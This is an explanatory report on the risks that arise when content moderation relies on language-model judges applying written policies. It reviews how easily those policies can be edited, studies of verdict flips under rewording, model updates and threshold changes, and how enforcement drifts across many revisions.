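# Risks of Near-Free Policy Changes When AI Models Enforce Written Rules

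## How a written policy is enforced by a model

Content moderation is deciding which posts, messages, images and other material may stay on an online service. Most services write down what they prohibit, in documents that run from a paragraph to many pages, and apply those documents to far more material than the people who wrote them could read. AI companies do much the same with the prompts people type into chatbots and the chatbots' answers.

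For about twenty years, large platforms relied on human reviewers, keyword filters, and machine-learning models that imitated the reviewers' past decisions. Since 2023, another method has spread, in which a service gives a language model its written rules and an item, and the model decides whether the item breaks them. Practitioners call this policy-as-prompt because the rules are in the model's prompt, or instructions. In this report, the policy text is the rules in the prompt, the judge is the model that reads them, and a verdict is the model's decision on one item, such as "violating" or "not violating".

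When a model enforces a written policy, the rules become much easier to change. A platform that once had to retrain its staff or its models can now edit a document, and the model applies the new wording from its next verdict. Retraining took time, during which the platform could consult people, notify users and review the change internally. Now these steps happen only if somebody arranges them. Whether this weakens or improves governance depends a good deal on which parts of changing a rule have become easier, which in turn depends on how enforcement works.

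Moving content moderation from people to AI systems is already contentious. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta responds that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and find 10 percent more violations. Both the complaints and Meta's response concern AI enforcement in general, which includes policy-as-prompt.

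### One rule change in three systems

Suppose a video game forum has always allowed talk about cheats, the programs that let a player see through walls or aim automatically. To ban posts that sell them, the policy team now writes one sentence, "Members may not offer cheats for sale."

If human reviewers enforce the forum's rules, there is more to do after writing that sentence. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that large platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, so policy teams write black-and-white rules and add clauses as edge cases turn up. The forum's team has to decide whether the rule covers a free cheat, a link to a seller's shop, or a post warning other players about a dishonest seller. Trainers then brief the reviewers, and supervisors check a sample of decisions and send corrections. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023)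 points out that some reviewers take longer than others to absorb a change. In the meantime, two similar posts can get different treatment. Reviewers may start applying the new rule on the first day, but consistent decisions take longer, and on a platform with hundreds or thousands of reviewers, most of the delay comes from coordination. One advantage of human reviewers is that they can ask questions when a rule confuses them.

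A trained classifier is a model that learned a rule from labelled examples and never reads the policy text, so editing the policy doesn't change how it classifies posts. Someone has to collect posts, including some that sell cheats, and annotators have to label them under the new rule. OpenAI says this usually takes thousands of examples. Engineers then train the model, test it on labelled posts that they held back from training, and choose a threshold, the score above which the forum removes a post. The forum's old labels would teach the model the old rule, because they mark cheat sales as permitted. The forum may also have too few posts selling cheats for the model to learn from. If the team decides a month later to exempt cheats for offline play, annotators have to relabel the posts and engineers have to retrain the model.

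With a judge, the policy writer adds the sentence to the policy text and saves the file. Each request to the judge contains the full policy, so the next request includes the new sentence without any work by an annotator, engineer or reviewer. In the format that the company Zentropi uses for its CoPE models, a request consists of a short instruction, the policy and the post. The model returns a single character, 1 if the post meets any of the policy's criteria or 0 if it does not.

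The written policy may still not settle edge cases such as the free cheat and the warning about a dishonest seller. The judge will return a 1 or a 0 for each anyway, and nobody at the forum will learn that the policy was unclear.

### Golden sets, precision and recall

We can learn how a judge handles such cases by comparing its decisions with those of people who know what the rule is for. OpenAI published a routine for this in August 2023, using GPT-4, then its strongest model. Policy experts write a guideline and use it to label a small number of examples, called the golden set. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the guideline, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity in the wording and clarify it. They repeat the labelling and comparison until they are satisfied with the guideline.

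On the forum, a golden set might include a post offering a game account with an aiming program already installed. The experts label the post a violation, but GPT-4 does not. Its stated reason is that the post sells an account. The experts can add a clause about bundled cheats, or they can conclude that they had never agreed on what the rule covered.

OpenAI claimed that the routine cut the work of developing and customising a policy from months to hours. The claim is about its own process and comes from a post inviting customers to adopt it. Even if the claim is accurate, experts spend those hours labelling examples and reading disagreements, and only the last step, in which the model adapts to the revised text, is instant. For large volumes, OpenAI also offered the option of using GPT-4's verdicts to train a much smaller model. A platform that does this pays less for each verdict but more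 for each policy change, because it has to generate new labels and retrain the smaller model.

Precision and recall summarise how well a judge does on a golden set. Suppose the forum's set holds 100 posts and the experts marked 20 of them as selling cheats. The judge flags 25 posts, of which 15 are among the experts' 20. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%, so ten innocent posts would come down. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%, so five posts selling cheats would stay up.

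The writer tries to close the gap by changing "offer cheats for sale" to "offer cheats for sale, directly or indirectly". The judge now flags 36 posts and catches 18 of the 20 sales, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 50%. Researchers often combine the two numbers into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.64, even though forum members now have 18 innocent posts removed instead of 10.

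### Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI has since built the method into its own products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the labels it gave content under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks turn up in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

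In October 2025 OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone may download and modify. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification and its reasoning. A developer can read that reasoning to see which clause caused a problem, but it is weaker evidence of why the model reached a particular verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

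In the report's main accuracy test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model matched the experts' golden set on every policy. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of items right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard 46.3%, the smaller 43.6%, and OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. These figures look low partly because of the all-or-nothing scoring. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right on only 59% of items. Still, services do apply many rules to each item, and OpenAI's best judge disagreed with the experts on at least one policy for almost half the items. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, scored in the ordinary way, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for Safety Reasoner.

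### Small judges: CoPE and PolicyLM

A model that writes out its reasoning before judging is slow and expensive to run on every message, so several groups have trained small models to read a policy and answer at once. But a small model can score fairly well on a test without using the policy at all. For example, it may have learned roughly what hate speech looks like, and most hate speech policies match that general notion most of the time. Such a model's decisions would not change when the policy is edited.

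Zentropi trained its Content Policy Evaluator (CoPE) with a method that Chakrabarti and colleagues call contradictory example training. The training data pair the same post with policies that require opposite labels. One hate speech policy might prohibit only violent threats against a few named groups, while another might prohibit slights against many. A mildly insulting post complies with the first and violates the second. The model is trained on both pairings. If it relied on a general impression of hatefulness, it would get one of them wrong, so it can label both correctly only by using the policy text. For each of seven subjects, including harassment, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four others ranging from permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five variants of each policy by deleting a definition or a protected category,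 which gave 15 to 25 policies per subject for the same posts.

All of this requires many correct labels, which the team produced using a procedure it called binocular labelling. A language model rephrases a policy without changing its meaning, and an automated labelling tool applies both versions to the same posts. People then review only the posts whose two labels differ, and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity that caused the differences. They repeat the cycle until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9. This saves a lot of human labour, but it works only for policies clear enough to reach that threshold, and Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that policies on highly subjective categories may not reach it.

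The first model, CoPE-A-9B, has 9 billion parameters. The team tested it on posts and policy variants held out of training, and on Ethos, a hate speech benchmark from other researchers. They compared it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the preceding generation that they estimated to be about a hundred times larger.

| Test | CoPE-A-9B: precision / recall / F1 | GPT-4o: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
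| Hate speech | 89% / 93% / 91% | 97% / 78% / 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% / 88% / 84% | 91% / 78% / 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% / 87% / 90% | 64% / 89% / 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% / 89% | 95% / 72% / 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% / 88% | 84% / 93% / 88% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% / 73% | 100% / 17% / 30% |

CoPE leads clearly only on Zentropi's own tests, where the policies have the same format and authors as the training material. On Ethos, CoPE and GPT-4o tie on F1, but CoPE flags more innocent posts and GPT-4o misses more hateful ones. A platform choosing between them would be choosing how strictly to enforce the same policy text. The team tested only in US English.

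Zentropi's model card for its second-generation model, *CoPE-B-A4B*, last updated in May 2026, reports average precision of 0.74, recall of 0.90 and F1 of 0.81 across the seven subjects. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, 0.95 and 0.78. About a quarter of the new model's flags were therefore wrong, compared with about a third of GPT-5.4's. On sexual content, however, the new model's F1 was 0.81, down from 0.95 for the old model. To fix this, Zentropi recommends writing a policy that better matches the customer's golden set. It also tells customers to recalibrate their thresholds and rework policies they had tuned for the old model, so changing models creates policy work even for a platform that did not want to change its rules.

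In autumn 2026 these small judges became part of a wider trend toward decision models, language models that pick among preset options and report a confidence for each instead of writing text. In October, more than one in four AI requests routed by the cloud company Vercel went to such models, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026), though that figure covers all uses, not just policy enforcement. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a decision model that checks one item against many policies in a single pass. It scored 0.766 on the company's benchmark of how well verdicts follow the supplied policy, compared with 0.634 for the May model.

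Two weeks earlier, the company Musubi had released PolicyLM-1.7B, a judge small enough to run on a laptop. It reads the platform's policy with every message, checks a short message in 35 milliseconds on average, and applies policy changes at once, according to Europa Press' *Musubi Labs presenta un modelo pequeño y abierto para la moderación* (2026), which draws on Musubi's announcement. Live chat has long depended on fixed classifiers because models that write out an answer take seconds per check, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak's *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (2026). Chat rules therefore stayed expensive to change. PolicyLM instead returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of violation, and lets platforms apply custom rules to chat, game lobbies and direct messages.

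### What "nearly free" covers

Writing and deploying a policy edit is now nearly free, but finding out what it does still takes money and expert time.

Changing a written rule does not always change the model's verdicts. Musubi's documentation for an earlier, smaller model (1 billion parameters), which appears in Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, warns that the model decides mostly from the content and that changing one rule does not reliably flip the verdict. The warning may not hold for the model's successor, but it shows that a model can accept any policy text and still apply it poorly. The same page recommends different thresholds for different purposes. With a custom policy, the balanced setting flags anything scoring above 0.115 and the high-precision setting anything above 0.435, so a post that scores 0.3 is flagged only under the balanced setting. The rule in force, meaning the rule that verdicts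 actually follow, therefore depends on these settings and the choice of model as well as on the text.

An edit can also change verdicts that its author didn't mean to change. Zentropi observes that when an ordinary language model is asked several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy affects its verdict on another. If so, the forum's new sentence about cheats could change some verdicts on harassment. Small changes in wording can affect verdicts too, even when the meaning stays the same.

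To detect any of this, the forum needs labelled examples, but its existing golden set contains no cheat sales because the rule is new. If the judge catches 15 of 20 sales, the measured recall is 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 51% and 91%. Halving that range takes roughly four times as many examples, even with cheaper models, and an expert has to read each one. Practitioners recognise the need for checking. In its 2026 workshop *Does a model follow your rules?*, ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, asked participants to bring a section of their own rules with three to five examples and see where several models disagreed with them. That many examples can expose a misunderstanding but are far too few to measure an error rate.

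A large model used as a judge is easier to change than a trained classifier but more expensive to run. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the cost of frontier models such as GPT-4o at cents per call, for platforms that make billions of decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion verdicts cost $10 million. OpenAI names two specific limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard: it takes time and computing power to run, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it. OpenAI suggests that training such a classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. Small judges have since eased the cost problem. Accuracy remains more of a concern, because the published comparisons for CoPE are mostly with general models and with classifiers built for other categories, and a classifier trained on a platform's own labels is harder to beat.

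Platforms use fast classifiers to limit how much content slower models have to review. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on all content, tunes them for high recall, and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. In some cases it runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not wait, and intervenes afterwards if the model flags something unsafe. ROOST likewise recommends fast first-pass filters, with slower models for the harder cases.

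Editing the policy has limited effect when a first-stage classifier selects which posts reach the judge. Suppose a forum bans the sale of cheats, but its classifier was trained last year, when selling them was allowed. The classifier wasn't trained to flag a polite advertisement for an aiming program, so the post never reaches the judge and the new rule isn't applied to it. To enforce the ban, the forum has to retrain the classifier with new labels, or send far more posts to the judge and pay for the extra verdicts.

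## When has a policy changed?

The forum had changed its written rule, but the old rule still applied in practice to the cheat advertisement because it never reached the judge. The rule in force is the set of verdicts that the whole system, including any filter that selects what the judge reads, would return on every item it might receive.

Under this definition, "the policy changed" can describe three situations. A service may edit the text while the verdicts stay the same, and so announce a ban that it doesn't enforce. The verdicts may also change on their own, and members then lose posts under a rule that nobody edited. Or both may change, which is what people usually mean, though the verdicts don't always change as the editor intended.

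A service can run the old and new versions of a rule on the same posts and count the verdicts that differ. The count needs a correction because many AI judges also change some verdicts when they get the identical prompt twice. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of repeat comparisons, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If a forum using that model corrected a typo in its rules and 7% of verdicts changed, it might think the correction had caused the changes, even though rerunning the old text would have changed about as many.

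### Testing judges for policy invariance

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran that experiment in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* to try to separate the effects of a policy's wording from those of its meaning. They tested for a property they call policy invariance, which has three principles. If the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, verdicts should stay the same. If the policy becomes stricter or more lenient, verdicts should move in that direction, by an amount that fits the change. Any remaining instability should fall on ambiguous cases, where informed people disagree too. Testing rewordings alone would not be enough, since a judge that ignored the policy altogether would pass.

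Judges had to classify 500 records of AI agents carrying out tasks as safe or unsafe under a six-point policy, which prohibited actions such as helping with illegal activity and sharing a user's data without authorization. Of these records, 300 came from ASSEBench, a benchmark whose human annotators had labelled each record by both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues chose 150 records whose two labels matched, which they counted as clear, and 150 whose labels differed, which they counted as ambiguous. The other 200 records came from R-Judge, a benchmark with one label per record.

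A language model then rewrote policy clauses such as "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" in five ways. Three kinds of rewrite were meant to preserve the meaning. They rearranged the sentence, used synonyms such as "is prohibited from", or moved the exception for authorized sharing to the front. The other two shifted the emphasis, either by weakening "must not" to "should avoid" or describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Three annotators compared each meaning-preserving rewrite with its original on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions, and the default when in doubt. They accepted a rewrite only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

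For each judge and each kind of rewrite, Weng and colleagues calculated the excess flip rate:

excess flips = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate on identical reruns

The second term comes from running the original prompt three times on each record and comparing the runs in pairs. If the verdicts are safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs differ. DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts differed in 5.0% of pairs. Its excess after the exceptions were moved was 9.1%, so about 14.1% of its verdicts flipped in total.

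The main judges were four small, inexpensive models of the kind services use in bulk. A fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was OpenAI's flagship of its generation.

| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Excess flips, exception moved | Excess flips, all meaning-preserving rewrites | Flips, strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
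| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All the small judges except GPT-5.4-mini had a statistically significant excess across the meaning-preserving rewrites. Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the highest excess, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% on rearranged sentences. Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed answers, and its excess on rearranged sentences was only 2.1% in a later repeat of the test.

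The last column shows that judges do respond to what a policy means. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version covered the same six subjects with phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and leaned toward "safe". Switching from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 flips went from unsafe to safe.

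The small judges' labels moved in the right direction, but possibly too far. People had given each of the clear records the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, yet the small judges flipped their labels on 30% to 68% of those records. The comparison is rough because the annotators' standards were worded differently from these two policies. Still, it suggests that a policy writer who softens a few phrases could loosen enforcement much more than intended.

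### A moved exception clause

Of the three meaning-preserving rewrites, moving an exception produced the largest excess for every small judge except Gemini 3 Flash, though GPT-5.4-mini's 2.7% was not statistically significant. One could argue that this rewrite does change the meaning. The original clause prohibits sharing without authorization, while the rewritten example says that sharing with authorization "is acceptable". The original doesn't say that, and authorized sharing might be wrong for some other reason. Weng and colleagues reply that the order of clauses implies no priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy. Their annotators agreed that the rewrites were equivalent.

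The verdicts matter more than this argument to the people whose posts the judge reads. If an edit flips more verdicts than rerunning the judge on the unedited policy would, the rule in force has changed, even if a careful reader would find no new meaning in the text. The danger is that a service could treat the edit as formatting and never decide whether it wanted the change.

Suppose a service uses DeepSeek-V3.2 for a million verdicts a day and moves its exceptions to the top of the policy. If the 9.1% excess carried over, the edit would flip about 91,000 verdicts a day, on top of the roughly 50,000 that would flip on a rerun anyway. This estimate is loose, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 14.6%, or 32,000 to 146,000 verdicts, and because records of agents at work may be harder to judge than ordinary posts. The service might not notice even a large effect in its daily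 totals, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

On clear records alone, the small judges' excess across the meaning-preserving rewrites was 2.7% to 6.5%, leaving out Gemini's malformed answers, so hard cases don't account for all of the excess. In one clear case, an agent found public-health material online and republished it. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek-V3.2 returned "safe" on all three runs of the original policy. Under rewrites that used synonyms or put the exception first, the same judge returned "unsafe" and cited copyright.

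Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of the small judges' flips were on clear records after a meaning-preserving rewrite. This share depends partly on the mix of cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2, two-thirds of the records labeled clear or ambiguous were clear, and three of the five rewrites preserved meaning, so 40% of its flips would fall in this group if they were spread evenly. The actual share was 43%. The third principle requires flips to be concentrated on ambiguous cases, and DeepSeek's were not. Leaving out the moved exceptions lowers the range for the four judges to 15% to 34%.

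GPT-5.6-sol did better. Rewording flipped no more of its verdicts than rerunning did, and all 118 of its flips from the strict to the lenient policy went the expected way. But 31% of its flips were on clear records after meaning-preserving rewrites, which Weng and colleagues count as a failure. They combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of strictness flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear records after meaning-preserving rewrites)

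Negative excess and negative scores both count as zero. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, which Weng and colleagues label "fragile", and loses all its points on the last term. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70. Since GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, its clear-case flips are more likely due to rerun noise than to sensitivity to wording. This noise is still a problem for users, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on 6.3% of comparisons decides some of them arbitrarily under any policy text.

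A good result on one policy may not carry over to another, so a forum would have to test its judge on its own rules. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess went from the smallest among the four small judges to the largest, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

### Version tags and timestamps

In a separate test on 200 ASSEBench records per judge, Weng and colleagues added a version number, a review date, an evaluator ID and a timestamp without changing the rules. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are not adjusted for rerun noise, which could explain much of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped on 5.0% of records, the same as its rerun rate in the main test.

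The direction of the flips is better evidence of an effect. Across the four judges, 35 of the 43 flips went from safe to unsafe, and the imbalance was statistically significant for three of the judges. Weng and colleagues suggest that judges treat official-looking labels as a sign of strictness. If so, a service that puts a version number in its prompt for record-keeping might make enforcement slightly harsher. It can avoid this by storing the number outside the prompt.

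### Equal accuracy can hide different verdicts

A forum that tests an edit on its golden set will probably check accuracy, but individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists on a music service. GPT-4o-mini labelled each request as not violating or as belonging to a category such as hate or self-harm, using several versions of the policy with much the same content. Bullet points and sections gave the best accuracy, and a wordy version gave the worst.

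Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate over five runs, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the two prompts produced different verdicts on the same requests, a pattern that researchers call predictive multiplicity. Palla and colleagues don't report how many verdicts differed, or how many would have differed on a rerun. The model got roughly 445 requests wrong with each prompt. If these were the same requests, switching prompts would not change which ones the model got right. If the two sets of errors didn't overlap at all, about 890 requests would switch between right and wrong, while accuracy would stay about the same.

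Changing the order of the rules can have a similar effect. *LPG* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, scored 77.3% accuracy before the rules were shuffled and 77.7% afterwards, but its verdicts were consistent on only about 89% of items. Some of those flips may again be rerun noise, but checking accuracy alone would have missed them all. The forum therefore has to compare the old and new verdicts post by post, and experts should focus on the posts whose verdicts flip.

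### A new model under the same text

Replacing the judge can change more verdicts than rewording the policy. Weng and colleagues gave several small judges the same records and the same policy, and pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of verdicts. A service that switched from GPT-5.4-mini to Gemini 3 Flash would have changed 37% of its verdicts on those records without changing its written policy.

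Newer versions of the same model can differ just as much. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the same instructions each time. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and by 53 between an earlier and a later version of Gemini. In reruns on a smaller sample, at most five of about two dozen papers switched between accept and reject. When Guo added to the prompt that about 30% of submissions get in, the older Opus accepted 92% of papers and the newer one 12%. A new version doesn't always bring a large change, since OpenAI's models accepted at most 29% in every generation. Peer review is a different task from moderation, but here too the written instructions stayed the same while the model applying them changed.

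A service may not know that its judge has changed. When Weng and colleagues later collected verdicts from the same four small judges again, the strict-to-lenient switch flipped 24% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, down from 32% the first time. They suggest that providers may have updated the models in the meantime.

How a service should respond to a new model depends on how the scores changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of research proposals, using the same prompt, and looked for three kinds of change. If the new model scores everything higher or lower but keeps the items in the same order, the service can adjust its threshold. If the order changes, no threshold will restore the old verdicts, and the service has to score the items again. If the new model gives nearly everything the same score, the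 service shouldn't use it. This happened with one update of Mistral-Small, which gave 93% of proposals the same score. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to identify which problem a new judge has. This is much less work than rebuilding a golden set, but they tested their procedure on only a few model pairs.

### A new threshold

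Changing a threshold can change the rule in force without changing the policy's text or the judge. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a setup in which a judge called Shieldstral reads the social network Bluesky's full policy and scores each post on ten questions, one for each type of harm. A post counts as safe if every score is below 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make the rule more lenient, because posts whose highest score lay between 0.5 and 0.6 would count as safe.

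Raising the threshold can only change decisions from violating to safe, whereas rewording a rule can change them in either direction. A threshold change is therefore easier to predict, and an engineer usually makes it on purpose. It is also harder for members to see, because the threshold is stored in a configuration file rather than in the published rules.

Leaving the threshold alone doesn't guarantee stability either, since a score of 0.5 may mean something different after a model update. OpenAI's moderation service uses a trained classifier, and the company warns in its guide that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate as it upgrades the model. One developer complained in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive* that a new version flagged about 1,000 items a day, up from about 10 with the old one, and that raising the thresholds had not solved the problem. This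 is a single forum report, but it is consistent with OpenAI's warning.

### New text, old verdicts

The opposite failure is a judge that receives a new rule but keeps applying its own idea of what is safe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges for this, including general models and three built for safety. Their main test used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, which people had labelled by topic and severity. With these labels, they could work out the correct verdicts under a different policy without relabelling everything.

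Alloula and colleagues first removed the definition of "unsafe" from the policy given to AI judges. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges apparently didn't need the policy to get most answers right. The researchers then tried two new definitions. One made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sexual content unsafe, and the other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even neutral information. To follow these definitions, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%.

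Difficulty understanding instructions doesn't fully explain the judges' failures. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "Category A" and "Category B" and removed any mention of safety, judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions. The A/B prompt also set out the criteria for each topic more explicitly, which may account for some of the improvement. In another test, the policy made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges followed this rule almost perfectly on texts about sports and school subjects, but the Claude models misjudged 15% to 35% of harmful prompts, which were safe under the rule.

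Weng and colleagues' large flip rates seem to conflict with these findings, probably because the two teams changed different things. The strict and lenient policies covered the same subjects and differed in how cautious the judge should be, which is a familiar kind of instruction. Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects were acceptable, sometimes contradicting what the models had learned in training. They also knew how many verdicts should change, while Weng and colleagues knew only the expected direction. A forum that asks its judge to be less strict will probably see verdicts change. But if it allows something that most AI companies prohibit, such as frank discussion of self-harm in a support group, the judge may keep removing it.

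The two studies also appear to disagree about how much wording matters. Alloula and colleagues tried three rewordings of their prompt and found that most judges' accuracy barely changed, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the playlist experiment shows that accuracy can stay level while verdicts flip, so their result doesn't rule out the effects that Weng and colleagues measured.

Deleting a rule is a simpler test of whether a judge uses the text. *LPG* took items that broke a policy and removed only the rules they broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with its reasoning mode on. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. A service that used a judge like this and repealed a rule would still enforce it in most of these cases.

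Newer judges can do better when their developers train them for this. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a small judge scored 88.2 on a test with policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8 of a much larger general model, although the judge's developers built the test themselves. But *SafePyramid* (2026) evaluated ten frontier models and five configurable safety models and found them "far from reliable", especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept, both of which are common in real moderation policies.

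### What outsiders can learn from the text

Regulators and users usually see at most the instructions, not the verdicts. To examine whether seeing the instructions is a sound basis for oversight, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that make claims about system-level instructions, the standing instructions that developers give a model, whether it serves as a judge or an ordinary chatbot. The papers contradict each other on most of the goals that matter for governance. Some report that instructions make models safer or more consistent, while others find that models forget rules in long conversations or follow lower-priority instructions over higher-priority ones.

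Governments have nevertheless begun to rely on system prompts. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies selling language models to federal agencies may show that a model is ideologically neutral by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the system prompt in the material for evaluators of the most advanced models. Neumann and colleagues observe that the EU code links the prompt more directly to testing, but they criticise both approaches because the US rules don't specify how to assess a prompt's effect on behaviour and the EU code doesn't specify how to check that the effect is stable. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", in which policymakers believe they have dealt with a risk because they can read and edit a sentence about it. A company could also meet a disclosure requirement with a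 well-written prompt that its model doesn't follow.

The review collects researchers' claims and doesn't measure how often instructions fail, so it can't show how large the problem is for judges. The experiments with judges support a narrower version of the warning, in which reading the text still helps predict verdicts. Someone who saw a policy go from "no exceptions" to "clearly and significantly" could have predicted the direction of nearly every flip in the strict-to-lenient test. They couldn't have predicted whether a third or two-thirds of the verdicts would flip, because that depended on the judge. Nor could they have guessed that moving an exception would flip any. And if the provider had replaced the model in the meantime, any resulting change in verdicts would have come without an edit to the policy.

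## How rules drift over many revisions

Drift is the gradual movement of an enforced rule away from the rule that was approved. A forum that edits its cheat rule once can compare the verdicts before and after. Over a year, though, the policy team may edit the text fifty times, while the provider updates the judge, members invent new words for cheats, and the experts who label the golden set change their minds about what the rule covers. Each change can be too small to notice, but together they may leave the forum enforcing a rule that nobody approved.

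The four sources of drift leave different traces, so a forum can tell them apart if it keeps old posts, old labels and old versions of the rules.

| Source of drift | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Accumulated edits | The current text and an old text give different verdicts on the same posts with the same judge |
| Changed judge | An unchanged text gives different verdicts on stored posts |
| New content and language | Verdicts on stored posts stay the same, but the judge disagrees with experts more often on recent posts |
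| Shifting reviewers | Experts who label old posts again give different labels from before |

Editing the rule or changing the judge alters the rule in force. New slang doesn't, because the judge would have given the new word the same verdict a year ago, but the rule no longer catches what its authors meant it to catch. When the expert reviewers' judgments shift, the forum is measuring its judge against a different standard. If the judge agreed with the reviewers on 92% of posts last spring and agrees on 88% of newly labelled posts today, any of these four changes could be responsible, and the accuracy figures alone can't show which.

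### How small edits add up

Suppose each edit flips 1% of verdicts, and the team compares every draft with the version before it and accepts any change below 2%. All fifty edits pass. To work out how far the fiftieth version is from the original, note that a verdict differs from the original only if it has flipped an odd number of times, since a second flip restores it. Let d be the share of verdicts that already differ, and let the next edit flip a random share p of all verdicts. Then

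new d = d × (1 − p) + (1 − d) × p

The first part counts verdicts that already differed and didn't flip, and the second counts verdicts that matched the original until this edit. Starting from d = 0 and repeating this n times gives

d = (1 − (1 − 2p)^n) ÷ 2

With p = 1% and n = 50, this is (1 − 0.98^50) ÷ 2, or about 32%. The figure is 9% after ten edits and 43% after a hundred. It never passes 50%, the point at which the original verdict on a post no longer helps predict the current one.

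The formula assumes that each edit independently flips a random 1% of posts. Real edits probably flip borderline posts more often than clear ones. If all the flips fall within the same 10% of posts, each edit flips a tenth of that group. After fifty edits, half the group has a different verdict, which is only 5% of all posts. The total drift is much smaller, but it all affects members who post near the boundary of the rule.

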